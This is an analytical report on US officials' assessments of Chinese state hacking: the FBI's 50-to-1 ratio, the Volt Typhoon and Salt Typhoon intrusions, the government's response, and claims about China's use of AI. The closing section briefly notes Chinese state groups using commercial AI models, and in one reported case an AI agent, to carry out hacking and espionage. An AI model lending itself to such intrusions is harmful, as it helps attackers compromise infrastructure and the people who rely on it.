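# US officials' assessments of the scale of Chinese state hacking and its use of AI

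## How large is China's hacking program? The FBI's "50 to 1" claim, 2023–2024

On 27 April 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), told a subcommittee of the House Appropriations Committee that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1, even if all of those staff worked only on China. He was describing China's state hacking program, the intelligence officers, soldiers and hired companies that break into computer systems for the Chinese government. Over the following three years Wray and other senior officials said that the program had reached into American infrastructure and telephone networks, and that artificial intelligence would make it more dangerous. The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Most of the officials' statements concern particular intrusions, but the ratio was an attempt to estimate the size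 of the whole program, and outsiders can check one of the two numbers behind it.

Four agencies make most of the US government's public statements about Chinese state hacking. The FBI investigates intrusions inside the United States, warns victims and, with a court's permission, disables hackers' equipment. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence. When Wray made his claims, its director also led US Cyber Command, which attacks and defends computer networks for the military. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps federal agencies and the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power, water, transport and communications, protect their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies and issues the Annual Threat Assessment, their joint unclassified report on the main threats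 to the country.

Many of these statements rest on an attribution, a judgement about who carried out an intrusion. Investigators use the internet addresses behind the traffic, the accounts and servers the hackers rented, the habits evident in their tools and any secret intelligence the agencies have about the people. After a 2019 attempt to hack the space agency NASA, for instance, investigators traced addresses back to locations and email accounts in China, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*. One clue is rarely enough. Researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen, who followed the same group's equipment for a year, noted in *The infrastructure quartermaster* that an address alone cannot show where an operator is. Intelligence agencies therefore often attach a confidence level to a judgement. Confidence is high when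 good information from several sources agrees, moderate when the information is credible but thinly corroborated, and low when it is fragmentary. Even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong. Wray gave no confidence level for his claims about the size of China's hacking program.

### Three claims and a budget request

Alongside the ratio, Wray said that China has "a bigger hacking program than every other major nation combined" and has stolen more American personal and corporate data "than all other nations, big or small, combined" (Rev, *FBI Director Wray Appears Before House Committee to Discuss Agency Budget Transcript*, 2023). The three claims measure different things, though people often conflate them. The ratio compares headcounts, while the claim about data compares losses. To prove the claim about data, the FBI would need an estimate of theft by every government in the world, including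 undiscovered theft.

Wray did not say whether he meant that China's program was "bigger" in people, money or number of operations. Nor did he say whether "every other major nation" includes the United States. If it does, he was claiming that China outdoes America, Russia and every other serious hacking power combined, which is a much harder claim to support from public evidence than that China outdoes America's adversaries combined. The intelligence agencies were more careful in the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment. In the passage that Semafor quoted beside Wray's testimony, they ranked China first without saying by how much, calling it the "broadest, most active, and persistent cyber espionage threat" to American networks.

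Wray repeated the 50-to-1 ratio and the claim about a "bigger" hacking program on 31 January 2024, the day he announced an operation against routers hijacked by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security* (2024) is the transcript of that hearing, held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, made the claim about stolen data in his opening remarks and credited it to the FBI. Wray's second *Statement of Christopher A. Wray* (2024) of that year, given to House appropriators on 11 April, included both the ratio and the "bigger" program. The ratio had not changed in twelve months, which suggests that it was a rounded minimum set once rather than a running count.

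On all three occasions Wray was also discussing FBI funding. In April 2023 he asked for 192 more cyber positions and a little over $63 million. Some outlets misread the request. Semafor, for example, reported that the money would help employ 200 more FBI cyber agents, but the bureau's own summary, quoted in Warminsky's *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'*, lists 31 special agents, 8 intelligence analysts and 153 professional staff. In the Rev transcript, the subcommittee's chairman, Hal Rogers, put the cyber increase at $6.3 million, evidently a slip for $63 million, since he called it larger than a $53 million item for DNA testing. The day before the hearing, the House had passed a bill that the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Matt Cartwright, said meant a 22% cut for the FBI. When Cartwright asked what such a cut would do, Wray cited China's "bigger" hacking program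 a second time.

Wray's argument did not secure the funding he wanted. In June 2024 he told senators that the bureau's 2024 budget was almost $500 million below what it needed just to sustain its 2023 efforts, according to *FBI Chief Seeks $11.3 Billion Budget Amid 'Elevated Threats'* (Morgan, 2024). The FBI's 2025 request included only $7.0 million in new money for cyber investigations. Wray compared China's hackers with FBI staff because he was asking Congress to pay for those staff, which explains the ratio's odd construction but does not make it false.

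### Testing the ratio

Wray compared the number of Chinese hackers with the number of the FBI's cyber agents and intelligence analysts. Several outlets reported a broader comparison than he made. CircleID's *FBI Director Warns of Vastly Outnumbered US Cyber Intelligence Staff* (2023) did so in its headline, and Potomac Officers Club's *FBI Seeks Budget Increase in Fiscal 2024 to Address Cyber Capability Gaps* compared Chinese hackers with "U.S. hackers". Wray's figure leaves out the NSA, Cyber Command, CISA and the private security teams that guard most American networks.

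The FBI has given two rough figures for its cyber staff. Bryan Vorndran, then head of its cyber division, told Congress of "more than 800 cyber-trained agents", a number that appears in The Cipher Brief's *Targeting FBI Budget Makes Us More Vulnerable on Cyber*. In January 2024, Wray wrote of "over 1,000 cyber personnel" across the country in his first *Statement of Christopher A. Wray* (2024). At 50 to 1, Vorndran's figure implies at least 40,000 Chinese hackers and Wray's implies at least 50,000.

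These inferences are drawn from the ratio, so they cannot confirm it. In his testimony and written statements, Wray did not say how many Chinese hackers there are, define who counts as one or describe a method of counting. The FBI appears never to have published this information, and there is no independent count to check the claim against.

Even taken at face value, the ratio is a poor guide to what the money would have bought. If the FBI had 1,000 staff to China's 50,000 hackers, adding all 192 posts would lower the ratio from 50 to 1 to about 42 to 1. But most of those posts were for professional staff, and Wray compared the hackers with agents and analysts. Adding only the 39 agents and analysts would lower the ratio to 48 to 1.

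Adding the military changes the comparison far more. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) that the Defense Department had about 61,000 military and civilian staff in units that conduct cyberspace operations, plus over 9,500 contractors. Many of these people run and defend the military's own networks, so not all of them are counterparts of Chinese hackers. The table therefore includes a case that counts only a tenth of them. That share is an assumption, chosen to show how much the result depends on who is counted.

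| People counted on the US side | Number | Ratio, if China has 50,000 hackers |
|---|---|---|
| FBI cyber personnel | 1,000 | 50 to 1 |
| FBI, plus a tenth of the Defense Department's staff | 7,100 | 7 to 1 |
| FBI, plus all of the Defense Department's staff | 62,000 | 0.8 to 1 |
| The same, plus contractors | 71,500 | 0.7 to 1 |

Counting the NSA, CISA and private companies would lower the figure further. China's hackers also spy on the whole world, and some work for the police at home, whereas the FBI's cyber staff mainly protect one country. A fair comparison would count only the hackers who spend their time on American targets, and nobody outside the two governments can say how many there are.

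Wray partly answered this in January 2024, when he wrote that Chinese hackers attempt several operations a day inside the American internet, "where only the FBI has the authorities to monitor and disrupt". A Cyber Command team cannot take over an FBI agent's domestic cases. On that view, the FBI's staff is the right comparison for domestic investigations, and the real imbalance is worse than 50 to 1 because the same staff also handle Russia, Iran, North Korea and, in 2023, more than 100 kinds of ransomware (software that criminals use to lock up a victim's data for payment). The argument holds for investigations but not for national strength, which is what many readers took the number to measure.

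### Who counts as a Chinese hacker

The number of Chinese hackers is harder to estimate because much of the work is done outside government. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) both run hacking operations. Enabling companies are private firms that supply hacking tools, access or labour to the security services or the military. In an indictment unsealed in 2025, the Justice Department alleged that the MSS and the Ministry of Public Security, the national police, used "an extensive network of private companies and contractors" to break into computers while hiding the government's involvement. The indictment concerns i-Soon, a technology company that prosecutors say carried out hacking from about 2016 to 2023.

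Employees of such firms are hard to divide into hackers and non-hackers. In an earlier case, the Justice Department charged men from Chengdu 404, a company that sold security testing and data analysis and boasted of police and military customers. Prosecutors said its officers and employees also carried out criminal intrusions. A count of hackers could include everyone at such a firm, only those who carried out intrusions, or only those doing so on a given day.

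*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) is the most detailed official account of an enabling company. The FBI, NSA and Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force issued the advisory on 26 August, two years after Wray last used the ratio. The three agencies attribute QTFY, as the group calls itself, to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a company founded in 2018. They say that the company had business ties to MSS units and larger enabling companies, and that its members include former PLA personnel who use their old contacts to win contracts and subcontracts. Members also bought and sold break-in tools and access to victims' networks on a freelance market. One of the company's MSS partners, a unit in Guangxi, had signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. The FBI told The Record that QTFY also had customers outside the Chinese government. A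 count of state hackers could plausibly include such a subcontractor, omit it or count it twice.

QTFY is a clearer example of the problem with headcount, because its effect bears little relation to the size of its staff. One of its products, QScan, searched the internet for weak points and could test and exploit them automatically. On a single day in 2024 it handled over two million scanning and testing tasks. A person checking a hundred systems a day by hand would need 20,000 working days to match that. A second product, QTRouter, disguised where traffic came from, partly by passing it through a botnet, a network of hijacked devices such as home routers. The agencies found signs that Chinese government staff in several places used QTRouter alongside the company's own people. Lumen's researchers call the company a "quartermaster" because it equips several hacking groups at once.

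Activity is a flawed measure too. A task may be a single automated check of a web page, and of the 23 entries in the advisory's sample of QTFY's activity, eight record a failed attempt to get in. The government itself blurred the difference between attempted and successful intrusions. On the day of the advisory, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains that QScan and QTRouter depended on, and listed NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and four other federal bodies among QTFY's victims. Two days later it changed "victims" to "targets". *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) reported the department's explanation that all had been targets but the hackers had got into only some of them. NASA had patched its software in time. The FBI's affidavit did allege intrusions in September 2024 at three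 Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, another health agency and a maker of security devices. The Chinese embassy had responded to the original announcement by accusing the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear or discredit China".

People still do much of the work after software finds the openings. Lumen's researchers saw mostly brief automated probes from QScan, followed by longer sessions in which operators apparently tried to break into promising targets. Someone also has to choose the targets, read what comes back and replace equipment that the FBI takes away. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, counts QTFY's network as the third of its kind that the US government had disrupted since December 2023, and cites Lumen's finding that a sister network of the first has more than doubled in size since that first takedown.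 A large workforce, in government and in the companies around it, lets China run many campaigns at once and rebuild quickly after a loss. Headcount is a reasonable proxy for that endurance, and a rough figure would be enough if the FBI said whom it had counted.

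## Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon: the intrusions and the official response, 2023–2026

For most of the previous decade, US officials accused Chinese hackers mainly of theft. The Justice Department's first indictment of Chinese military hackers, in 2014, concerned companies' intellectual property, and officials later blamed China for taking bulk personal data, including federal employees' personnel files. On 24 May 2023, Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies described a group, Volt Typhoon, that appeared to have a different aim. Since mid-2021 it had been breaking into the networks of infrastructure organisations on the American mainland and in Guam, whose bases US forces would use in a war over Taiwan. Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future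 crisis, as Bamber and Shelley recount in *Major Cyber Incident* (2026). Officials call this pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access to a system in peacetime so as to disrupt it in a later conflict.

In 2021, CISA and the FBI published an account of Chinese intrusions at gas pipeline operators between 2011 and 2013, and judged that the hackers wanted to be able to damage or disrupt the pipelines. General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, was therefore not quite right when he told Congress that the May 2023 advisory was the first to document Chinese activity against American critical infrastructure. Officials' description of a current campaign across several sectors was new in 2023.

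### Why the agencies inferred pre-positioning

CISA, the NSA and the FBI published the fullest official assessment of Volt Typhoon on 7 February 2024, in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. They had confirmed intrusions mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. After helping victims investigate, they judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these services.

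The group hid its traffic by sending it through a botnet of home and small-office routers. Once inside a network, its operators used stolen administrator passwords and the management tools already on the victim's computers, a practice known as "living off the land". Security software that looks for unfamiliar programs had little to find. In some cases the intruders may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login would look odd. The agencies saw signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

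The agencies inferred the group's motive from its choice of victims and what it did after breaking in. Some victims were small organisations that mattered mostly because they served a larger one or an important location. After taking passwords, the intruders did little except study the network, and they came back over several years to update what they had stolen. They also looked for a way from office computers to operational technology, the equipment that runs pumps, valves and power supplies. At one victim, they reached one control system and could have reached a second.

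The group's access to control systems is the best evidence that it was preparing for disruption rather than spying, since a spy has little use for the controls of a water plant. The apparent lack of theft is weaker evidence, because the agencies found that the group deleted selected logs to cover its tracks, which could also have hidden theft. The agencies gave no total for the victims or for the control systems the group could reach. Canada's cyber agency, which joined the advisory, thought the direct threat was probably lower to Canadian infrastructure than to US infrastructure, which is consistent with a plan aimed at American forces.

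### The January 2024 hearing

A week before the advisory, the heads of the agencies had made the same case to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Wray repeated his 50-to-1 ratio and announced that the FBI and its partners had identified hundreds of routers hijacked by Volt Typhoon and, with a court's permission, had cut off the access they gave the group. He said China's hackers were preparing "to wreak havoc and cause real-world harm", and that harming civilians was part of the plan.

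In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline interrupted fuel supplies to the East Coast for several days. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, asked the committee to imagine many pipelines failing together, along with telephones, water treatment, trains and air traffic control. She said Beijing believed the resulting panic would crush American will to defend Taiwan. CISA's teams had already removed Chinese intruders from aviation, water, energy and transportation networks, but she said the intrusions they had found were probably "just the tip of the iceberg". "We've made it easy on them," she said, putting part of the blame on American software makers for leaving basic flaws in their products.

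Easterly was more measured in her written testimony to the House Select Committee. She called Chinese hackers "almost certainly capable" of disrupting some infrastructure services, including pipelines and railways, and said that "some" of the victims had no intelligence value that would explain why they were targeted. Those statements are far from showing that China could cause every failure in her scenario at once. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, acknowledged that Chinese code had not yet disrupted any American network.

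Krishnamoorthi and the Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, both spoke of malware inside utilities, which Gallagher compared to bombs placed on bridges. But according to the agencies' advisory, Volt Typhoon avoided leaving malware behind, so its access depended mostly on stolen credentials. Defenders have to work out which credentials to replace, and the intruders would still have to come back and do the damage by hand.

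In the press release accompanying the advisory (NSA, 2024), the NSA's cybersecurity director, Rob Joyce, said the agencies had become better at understanding how far the group had spread. A month later he told reporters that they were still finding victims but would not say how many, according to Government Executive's *U.S. still finding victims of advanced China-linked hacking campaign, NSA official says*. He also thought China's leaders would set a "pretty high bar" for ordering an attack, which an invasion of Taiwan might meet. Joyce's view makes the threat conditional on a war, as Wray's and Easterly's warnings did less clearly.

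### Salt Typhoon inside the telephone companies

Salt Typhoon, the second Chinese state-sponsored group, came to public attention in autumn 2024 for an espionage campaign. In November the FBI and CISA said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records from several telecommunications companies, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that police and intelligence agencies had requested under court orders. Call records show who talks to whom, but the court-ordered requests may be more useful to a foreign intelligence service because they can show which of its agents US authorities are watching.

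White House officials put the number of breached American carriers at eight in early December 2024 and at nine by the end of the month. The Bloomberg journalist Ryan Gallagher reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) that the nine included Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and that the intruders targeted the phone of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. In August 2025 Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said the hackers had hit at least 200 American companies and had victims in 80 countries. The 200 include companies of all kinds, not only carriers.

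Leatherman's figures accompanied a joint advisory from the United States and a dozen other countries, which drew on investigations up to July 2025. CISA said the hackers were exploiting routers at telecommunications providers and keeping long-term access to telecommunications, transportation, lodging and military networks. In new disclosures, the agencies said that combined records from phone companies, hotels and transport firms would let Chinese intelligence track a person's movements as well as their calls. They also named three Chinese companies that they said supplied the military and the Ministry of State Security. By their account, Salt Typhoon had support from the same kind of companies as i-Soon and QTFY.

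The US government had some warning that the country's telephone networks were weak. In June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in them, and the agency kept it from the public for four years, according to Gallagher. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. That is hard to establish. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through the old signalling system the report criticised, although one said they had used it for early reconnaissance. Wyden's argument also assumes that Congress would have passed broader standards within about two years, but Congress has passed none in the two years since the hacks became public.

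A bipartisan House report of August 2026 said that three Chinese state carriers still had equipment and network links in the United States, even though the country had pushed them out of its market. The report raised the possibility that these footholds were connected to Salt Typhoon, according to *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the response achieved

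The government began with advisories, which probably did the most good for the least money. An intruder who relies on stolen passwords and ordinary tools is hard to spot until someone describes the pattern. Kristina Walter, director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, recalled that after the February 2024 advisory, infrastructure owners contacted the NSA to say they had found signs of Volt Typhoon and needed help (The Record, *NSA: Volt Typhoon was 'not successful' at persisting in critical infrastructure*).

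The router clean-ups worked quickly, but their effects were temporary. In December 2023 the FBI removed Volt Typhoon's malware from infected routers. A month later Wray put the number of routers in the "hundreds", while Lumen's researchers, who had helped to track the botnet, write of "thousands". The court order covered only routers in the United States, which may explain some of the gap. The Justice Department warned that restarting a cleaned router would undo the FBI's protection and leave the router open to reinfection.

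In September 2024 the FBI took over a much larger botnet, of more than 200,000 devices worldwide, which another China-linked group, Flax Typhoon, was using. The company running it, Integrity Technology Group, flooded the FBI's servers with traffic and regained some of the devices during a weekend-long struggle for control. Leatherman said at a 2025 conference that the company destroyed its own equipment once it learned that its opponent was the US government. But in April 2026 CISA and agencies in Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere warned again that Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon were using hijacked devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

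In January 2025, the Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group for its part in Flax Typhoon's intrusions and, two weeks later, Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology for direct involvement in Salt Typhoon's. These sanctions freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with it, which does little harm to a contractor whose main customer is the Chinese state. Their clearest benefit was to identify the companies publicly. They did not end Salt Typhoon's campaign, and federal officials still describe the group as an active threat, as Starks notes in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (2026).

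The government also tried regulation, then reversed itself. On 16 January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required telecommunications carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed that they certify a security plan every year. In November 2025, under a new chairman, the commission voted 2–1 to withdraw both. The majority called the ruling unlawful and ineffective, and pointed to carriers' voluntary commitments to make improvements. The duty had lasted ten months and the annual certification had never taken effect, so there is no record to show whether the rules would have worked.

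In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would have government and industry write a set of voluntary best practices within 18 months of its passage. Carriers could choose to be certified by outside assessors, and those that ignored the practices would face no penalty under them. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) presents the bill as a follow-up to the FCC's rollback. Cruz defends the voluntary approach by arguing that rigid mandates quickly go out of date.

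The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major hacks, might have established what the carriers did wrong. In 2024 it had blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese theft of government email. It had just begun work on Salt Typhoon, and had published no findings on the case, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025. Of all the steps since 2023, the dismissal is the hardest to defend on security grounds, because the inquiry would have cost little and the carriers had no reason to publish an account of their own mistakes.

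CISA meanwhile shrank from roughly 3,300 employees at the start of 2025 to the 2,540 listed in Homeland Security's plan for a government shutdown that September. Easterly left in January 2025, and the Senate did not confirm a successor that year; CISA quoted an acting director on the August advisory. The work Easterly had described to Congress, including searching victims' networks and advising small utilities in person, requires staff, and by her account the victims known in 2024 were a fraction of the total. Nobody outside the government can say how many intrusions the agency missed because it shrank.

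### "They really failed": the NSA's claim and Silent Train

In July 2025 Walter gave the most optimistic official assessment of Volt Typhoon, saying that the group had wanted to stay quietly inside American networks for a very long time and that "they really failed". At the same conference, Leatherman said that exposure had forced the hackers to pull back and replace their old methods, but added that "we're never going to dismantle the CCP hacking apparatus". Neither mentioned Salt Typhoon. The same day, a transparency group released a memo in which Homeland Security said that Salt Typhoon had breached a state's National Guard network.

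Fifteen months later, in October 2026, Lumen's Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026) showed that Volt Typhoon had kept breaking into important networks throughout. Lumen's researchers had been tracking a system of hijacked devices that they call Silent Train. Investigators can map and seize an ordinary botnet because it is a standing network. With Silent Train, the hackers link a few devices into a chain, use it against a chosen target, then clean up and discard it. The lead researcher, Mike Horka, said in Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (2026) that they could build a new chain in under two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average. In at least four campaigns, the hackers got in through software flaws that the makers did not yet know about.

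Over three years Lumen notified hundreds of victims, including telecommunications companies, government bodies, defence contractors, universities with military ties, and water, energy and transport operators. The victims were concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas. The total therefore covers far more than critical infrastructure, and Horka cautions that it is not a complete count. According to unnamed sources cited in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Energy Department facilities were also affected.

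Lumen first saw Silent Train in steady use in November 2023, shortly before the FBI disrupted the botnet that Silent Train is often said to have replaced. Volt Typhoon therefore already had a second route when it lost the botnet, and it relied on that route more afterwards. On this evidence, the FBI's operation deprived the group of a tool and delayed it, but did not end its access to American targets.

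Walter and Lumen can both be right, because they describe different activity. Walter was talking about the campaign that the agencies had exposed in 2023 and 2024, in which intruders used stolen passwords to stay inside networks for years. If defenders found most of those footholds, that campaign failed. Lumen's evidence concerns new break-ins, many of them brief. It does not show how long the group kept its access to each victim, though Horka saw the hackers taking passwords that could let them return over the long term.

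The evidence rules out the broader reading of Walter's words, that Volt Typhoon had lost its hold on American infrastructure, and better supports Leatherman's account that the hackers adapted. Silent Train had been running for about 20 months when Walter spoke, and Lumen was supporting government agencies while it investigated, so the NSA may well have known that the group was still getting in. Walter gave few details of how the agencies had beaten the group.

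Horka's team saw the hackers take documents about military operations and network layouts. "I think it's a combination of the two," he told Zetter (2026), for *Silent Train*, meaning espionage and pre-positioning. This also complicates the agencies' 2024 assessment that the group's behaviour did not look like espionage, and the stronger claim by Gallagher, the committee chairman, that sabotage was its "sole purpose". Stolen network plans would be useful for both. The targets' locations still favour the official view, since many of the organisations in those three states support American forces in the Pacific.

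Lumen has a commercial interest in this story, as it sells security services and was reportedly one of Salt Typhoon's victims. But it published far more about Volt Typhoon's methods than officials had. Zetter observes that officials had long called the group highly sophisticated while offering little evidence. Zorz (2026) reports in *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* that Cisco researchers described, on the same day, a group whose equipment overlaps considerably with Silent Train.

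### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

China publicly denies responsibility for both groups. Its officials have accused Washington of spreading disinformation about Salt Typhoon. In reports published during 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang called Dark Power. It said American agencies had invented the group's link to the Chinese state to win money from Congress and keep their surveillance powers.

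The motive is plausible, since Wray did ask for money at the January 2024 hearing and Joyce used his March briefing to call for the renewal of a contested surveillance law. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that officials invented the threat, and the ransomware theory fits the facts badly. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, whereas these intruders stayed silent for years. Private researchers and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand also support the American account, though a sceptic in Beijing would not count those agencies as independent because their countries are close US allies.

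Chinese officials may have come close to an admission in private. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, they linked the intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing US support for Taiwan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. The *Journal* called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. Some retellings, including SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, made the remarks sound more definite than they were.

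The *Journal*'s story relies on unnamed sources, and the Americans could have read too much into an ambiguous complaint about Taiwan policy. If they understood it correctly, the remark supports the agencies' view of Volt Typhoon's purpose as well as their attribution. A government that wants to deter the United States from defending Taiwan gains little from a threat that Washington cannot trace to it.

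## What officials said about China's use of AI, 2023–2026

Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon relied heavily on stolen passwords and poorly protected routers, but US officials warned throughout this period that artificial intelligence would make Chinese hackers more dangerous. They made three separate claims: that China wants to lead the world in AI, that Chinese organisations steal AI technology, and that Chinese hackers use AI when they break into computers. Officials often supported their warning with evidence for the first two claims rather than the third.

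Claims about China's AI ambitions, theft of AI technology and hackers' use of AI require different evidence. China's government announced its ambition in a 2017 plan that set 2030 as the date for leading the field. Investigators need records from the firm that lost AI technology to show that a company stole it. They need traces from an intrusion, or an AI company's logs of what hackers asked its model to do, to show that hackers use AI. Evidence of theft doesn't establish use in hacking, or the reverse, because a Chinese company can copy an American model that hackers never use, and hackers can use an American chatbot that nobody has stolen.

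### Wray and Easterly: warnings about the future

Wray said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023 that China had built its AI program on stolen intellectual property and sensitive data, and could use AI to advance its hacking. That October he met security chiefs from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. He told them he feared that AI would help China exploit the data it had already taken and make its hacking program much more effective.

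Chinese hackers have taken more records than people could read. At a January 2024 hearing, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party listed the health insurer Anthem and the federal government's personnel office among the victims. Software could plausibly match these stolen files against one another to pick out an engineer at a power company and draft a message the engineer would believe. If the engineer gave up a password, the hackers could reach more data and repeat the process.

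But officials had observed only the theft of personal data, which is different from stealing AI. Wray was predicting the rest, and he didn't always make the argument. In his opening statement at the January 2024 hearing, he cited the 50-to-1 ratio and the Volt Typhoon operation but didn't mention AI.

Easterly's warnings were predictions, and they were broader and less tied to China. In spring 2023 she compared AI with nuclear weapons, saying that governments had controlled those weapons and had reasons not to use them, while companies were releasing AI with little regulation. In a January 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay on elections, she and two co-authors expected that AI would help foreign governments, including China's, interfere in American voting, but would mostly amplify existing risks.

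In October 2025, after leaving CISA, Easterly argued in the same magazine that AI could help defenders find and repair the flawed software on which most hacking depends. This fits her complaint to the House Select Committee that American software makers had made hacking easy for China. If bad software is the main problem, AI makes fixing it more urgent but does not explain how Volt Typhoon got in.

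### Joyce: AI on the defenders' side

Rob Joyce had firmer evidence, because he was reporting something the NSA had observed, but it concerned American use of AI. In March 2024, shortly before he retired from the agency, he told reporters that AI was helping to find Chinese intruders in critical infrastructure, according to The Cipher Brief.

AI suited the task because Volt Typhoon left little malware for conventional security software to find. Common alarms for large amounts of data leaving a network also failed, because the group was not there to steal information, as Joyce (2024) explained in *The Threat to Our Nation's Critical Infrastructure*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee that May.

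However, an intruder with an employee's password doesn't behave as the employee does. The kind of software Joyce described learns from a network's records what each account normally does, such as when and where it logs in and which systems it opens, and flags departures from that pattern. A maintenance account that suddenly starts looking up the network's administrators stands out, even though its password is correct. An analyst could make the same comparison for one account, but not for every login at a large company.

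The method has limits. If intruders are already inside a network when the software starts learning, it may treat their behaviour as normal, and Volt Typhoon had been in some networks for at least five years. The group also deleted logs, and a small water utility may keep few of them. In his May testimony, Joyce credited the discovery to foreign intelligence combined with data from industry, including 11 internet and telecommunications companies that had put their names to the first advisory. He did not mention AI, which was probably one useful tool among several.

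Joyce was more sceptical about attackers' use of AI. "We're seeing more promise than impact at this point," he said at the March briefing. A month earlier, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported closing the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups, two of them Chinese, that had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. OpenAI concluded that its models gave such groups only limited help beyond what ordinary tools offered, which supports Joyce's view.

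A year later, Joyce still described the Chinese threat without mentioning AI. In *Testimony Before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (Joyce, 2025), he called it the most significant cybersecurity issue facing the country. He wanted to remove routers made by the Chinese-founded company TP-Link from American homes and businesses, and warned that dismissing new federal employees would "destroy a pipeline of top talent" needed to hunt for Chinese hackers.

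### Kaiser: AI already in use

In April 2025 Cynthia Kaiser, a deputy assistant director of the FBI, told the technology news site The Register that Chinese state-backed groups were using AI at every stage of their attacks, though not always successfully. Unlike Wray and Easterly, she was describing activity the government had already seen. According to TechSpot's summary of the interview, the FBI tracks which countries' hackers use AI and at what stages, and had found the broadest use among Chinese groups and criminals. Once hackers were inside a network, AI helped them map it and decide where to go next.

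Kaiser said that attackers were still exploring AI and had not automated an attack from end to end, which is less alarming than "every stage" sounds. Hackers who ask a chatbot for help with each task are using AI at every stage, but people are still running the attack. Chinese groups often got in through outdated devices and unpatched software, as they had before. TechSpot's summary includes no figures and no intrusion in which AI was decisive, so readers cannot judge how much AI helped.

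Part of her assessment soon went out of date. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used an AI agent (a language model connected to software tools) to carry out most of an espionage campaign.

### What the annual assessments said

The Annual Threat Assessment, which gives the intelligence agencies' joint view, draws a much weaker connection between China's AI and its hacking than Kaiser did when speaking for the FBI. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, presented the 2023 edition to Congress. The table compares its treatment of China with that in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2024), *Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) and *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

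| Edition | China's rank as a cyber threat | What the agencies wrote about China and AI | Did they tie AI to Chinese hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "probably" the "broadest, most active, and persistent cyber espionage threat" | Its AI and data analysis "could expand beyond domestic use" | No |
| 2024 | "the most active and persistent cyber threat" | AI is a priority industry, with uses in propaganda, weapons and intelligence | Not directly |
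| 2025 | "the most active and persistent cyber threat" | It wants to displace the US by 2030; its military "probably plans" to use language models | Yes, as a prediction |
| 2026 | "the most active and persistent cyber threat" | It is the "most capable competitor" and aims to lead by 2030 | No |

The agencies stated the ranking more firmly in 2024 than in 2023. They dropped "probably", stopped limiting the threat to espionage, and added critical infrastructure to the networks at risk. Microsoft and the agencies had exposed Volt Typhoon between the two editions. The wording barely changed after 2024, and the agencies didn't say in any of the four editions how far China was ahead of Russia or anyone else.

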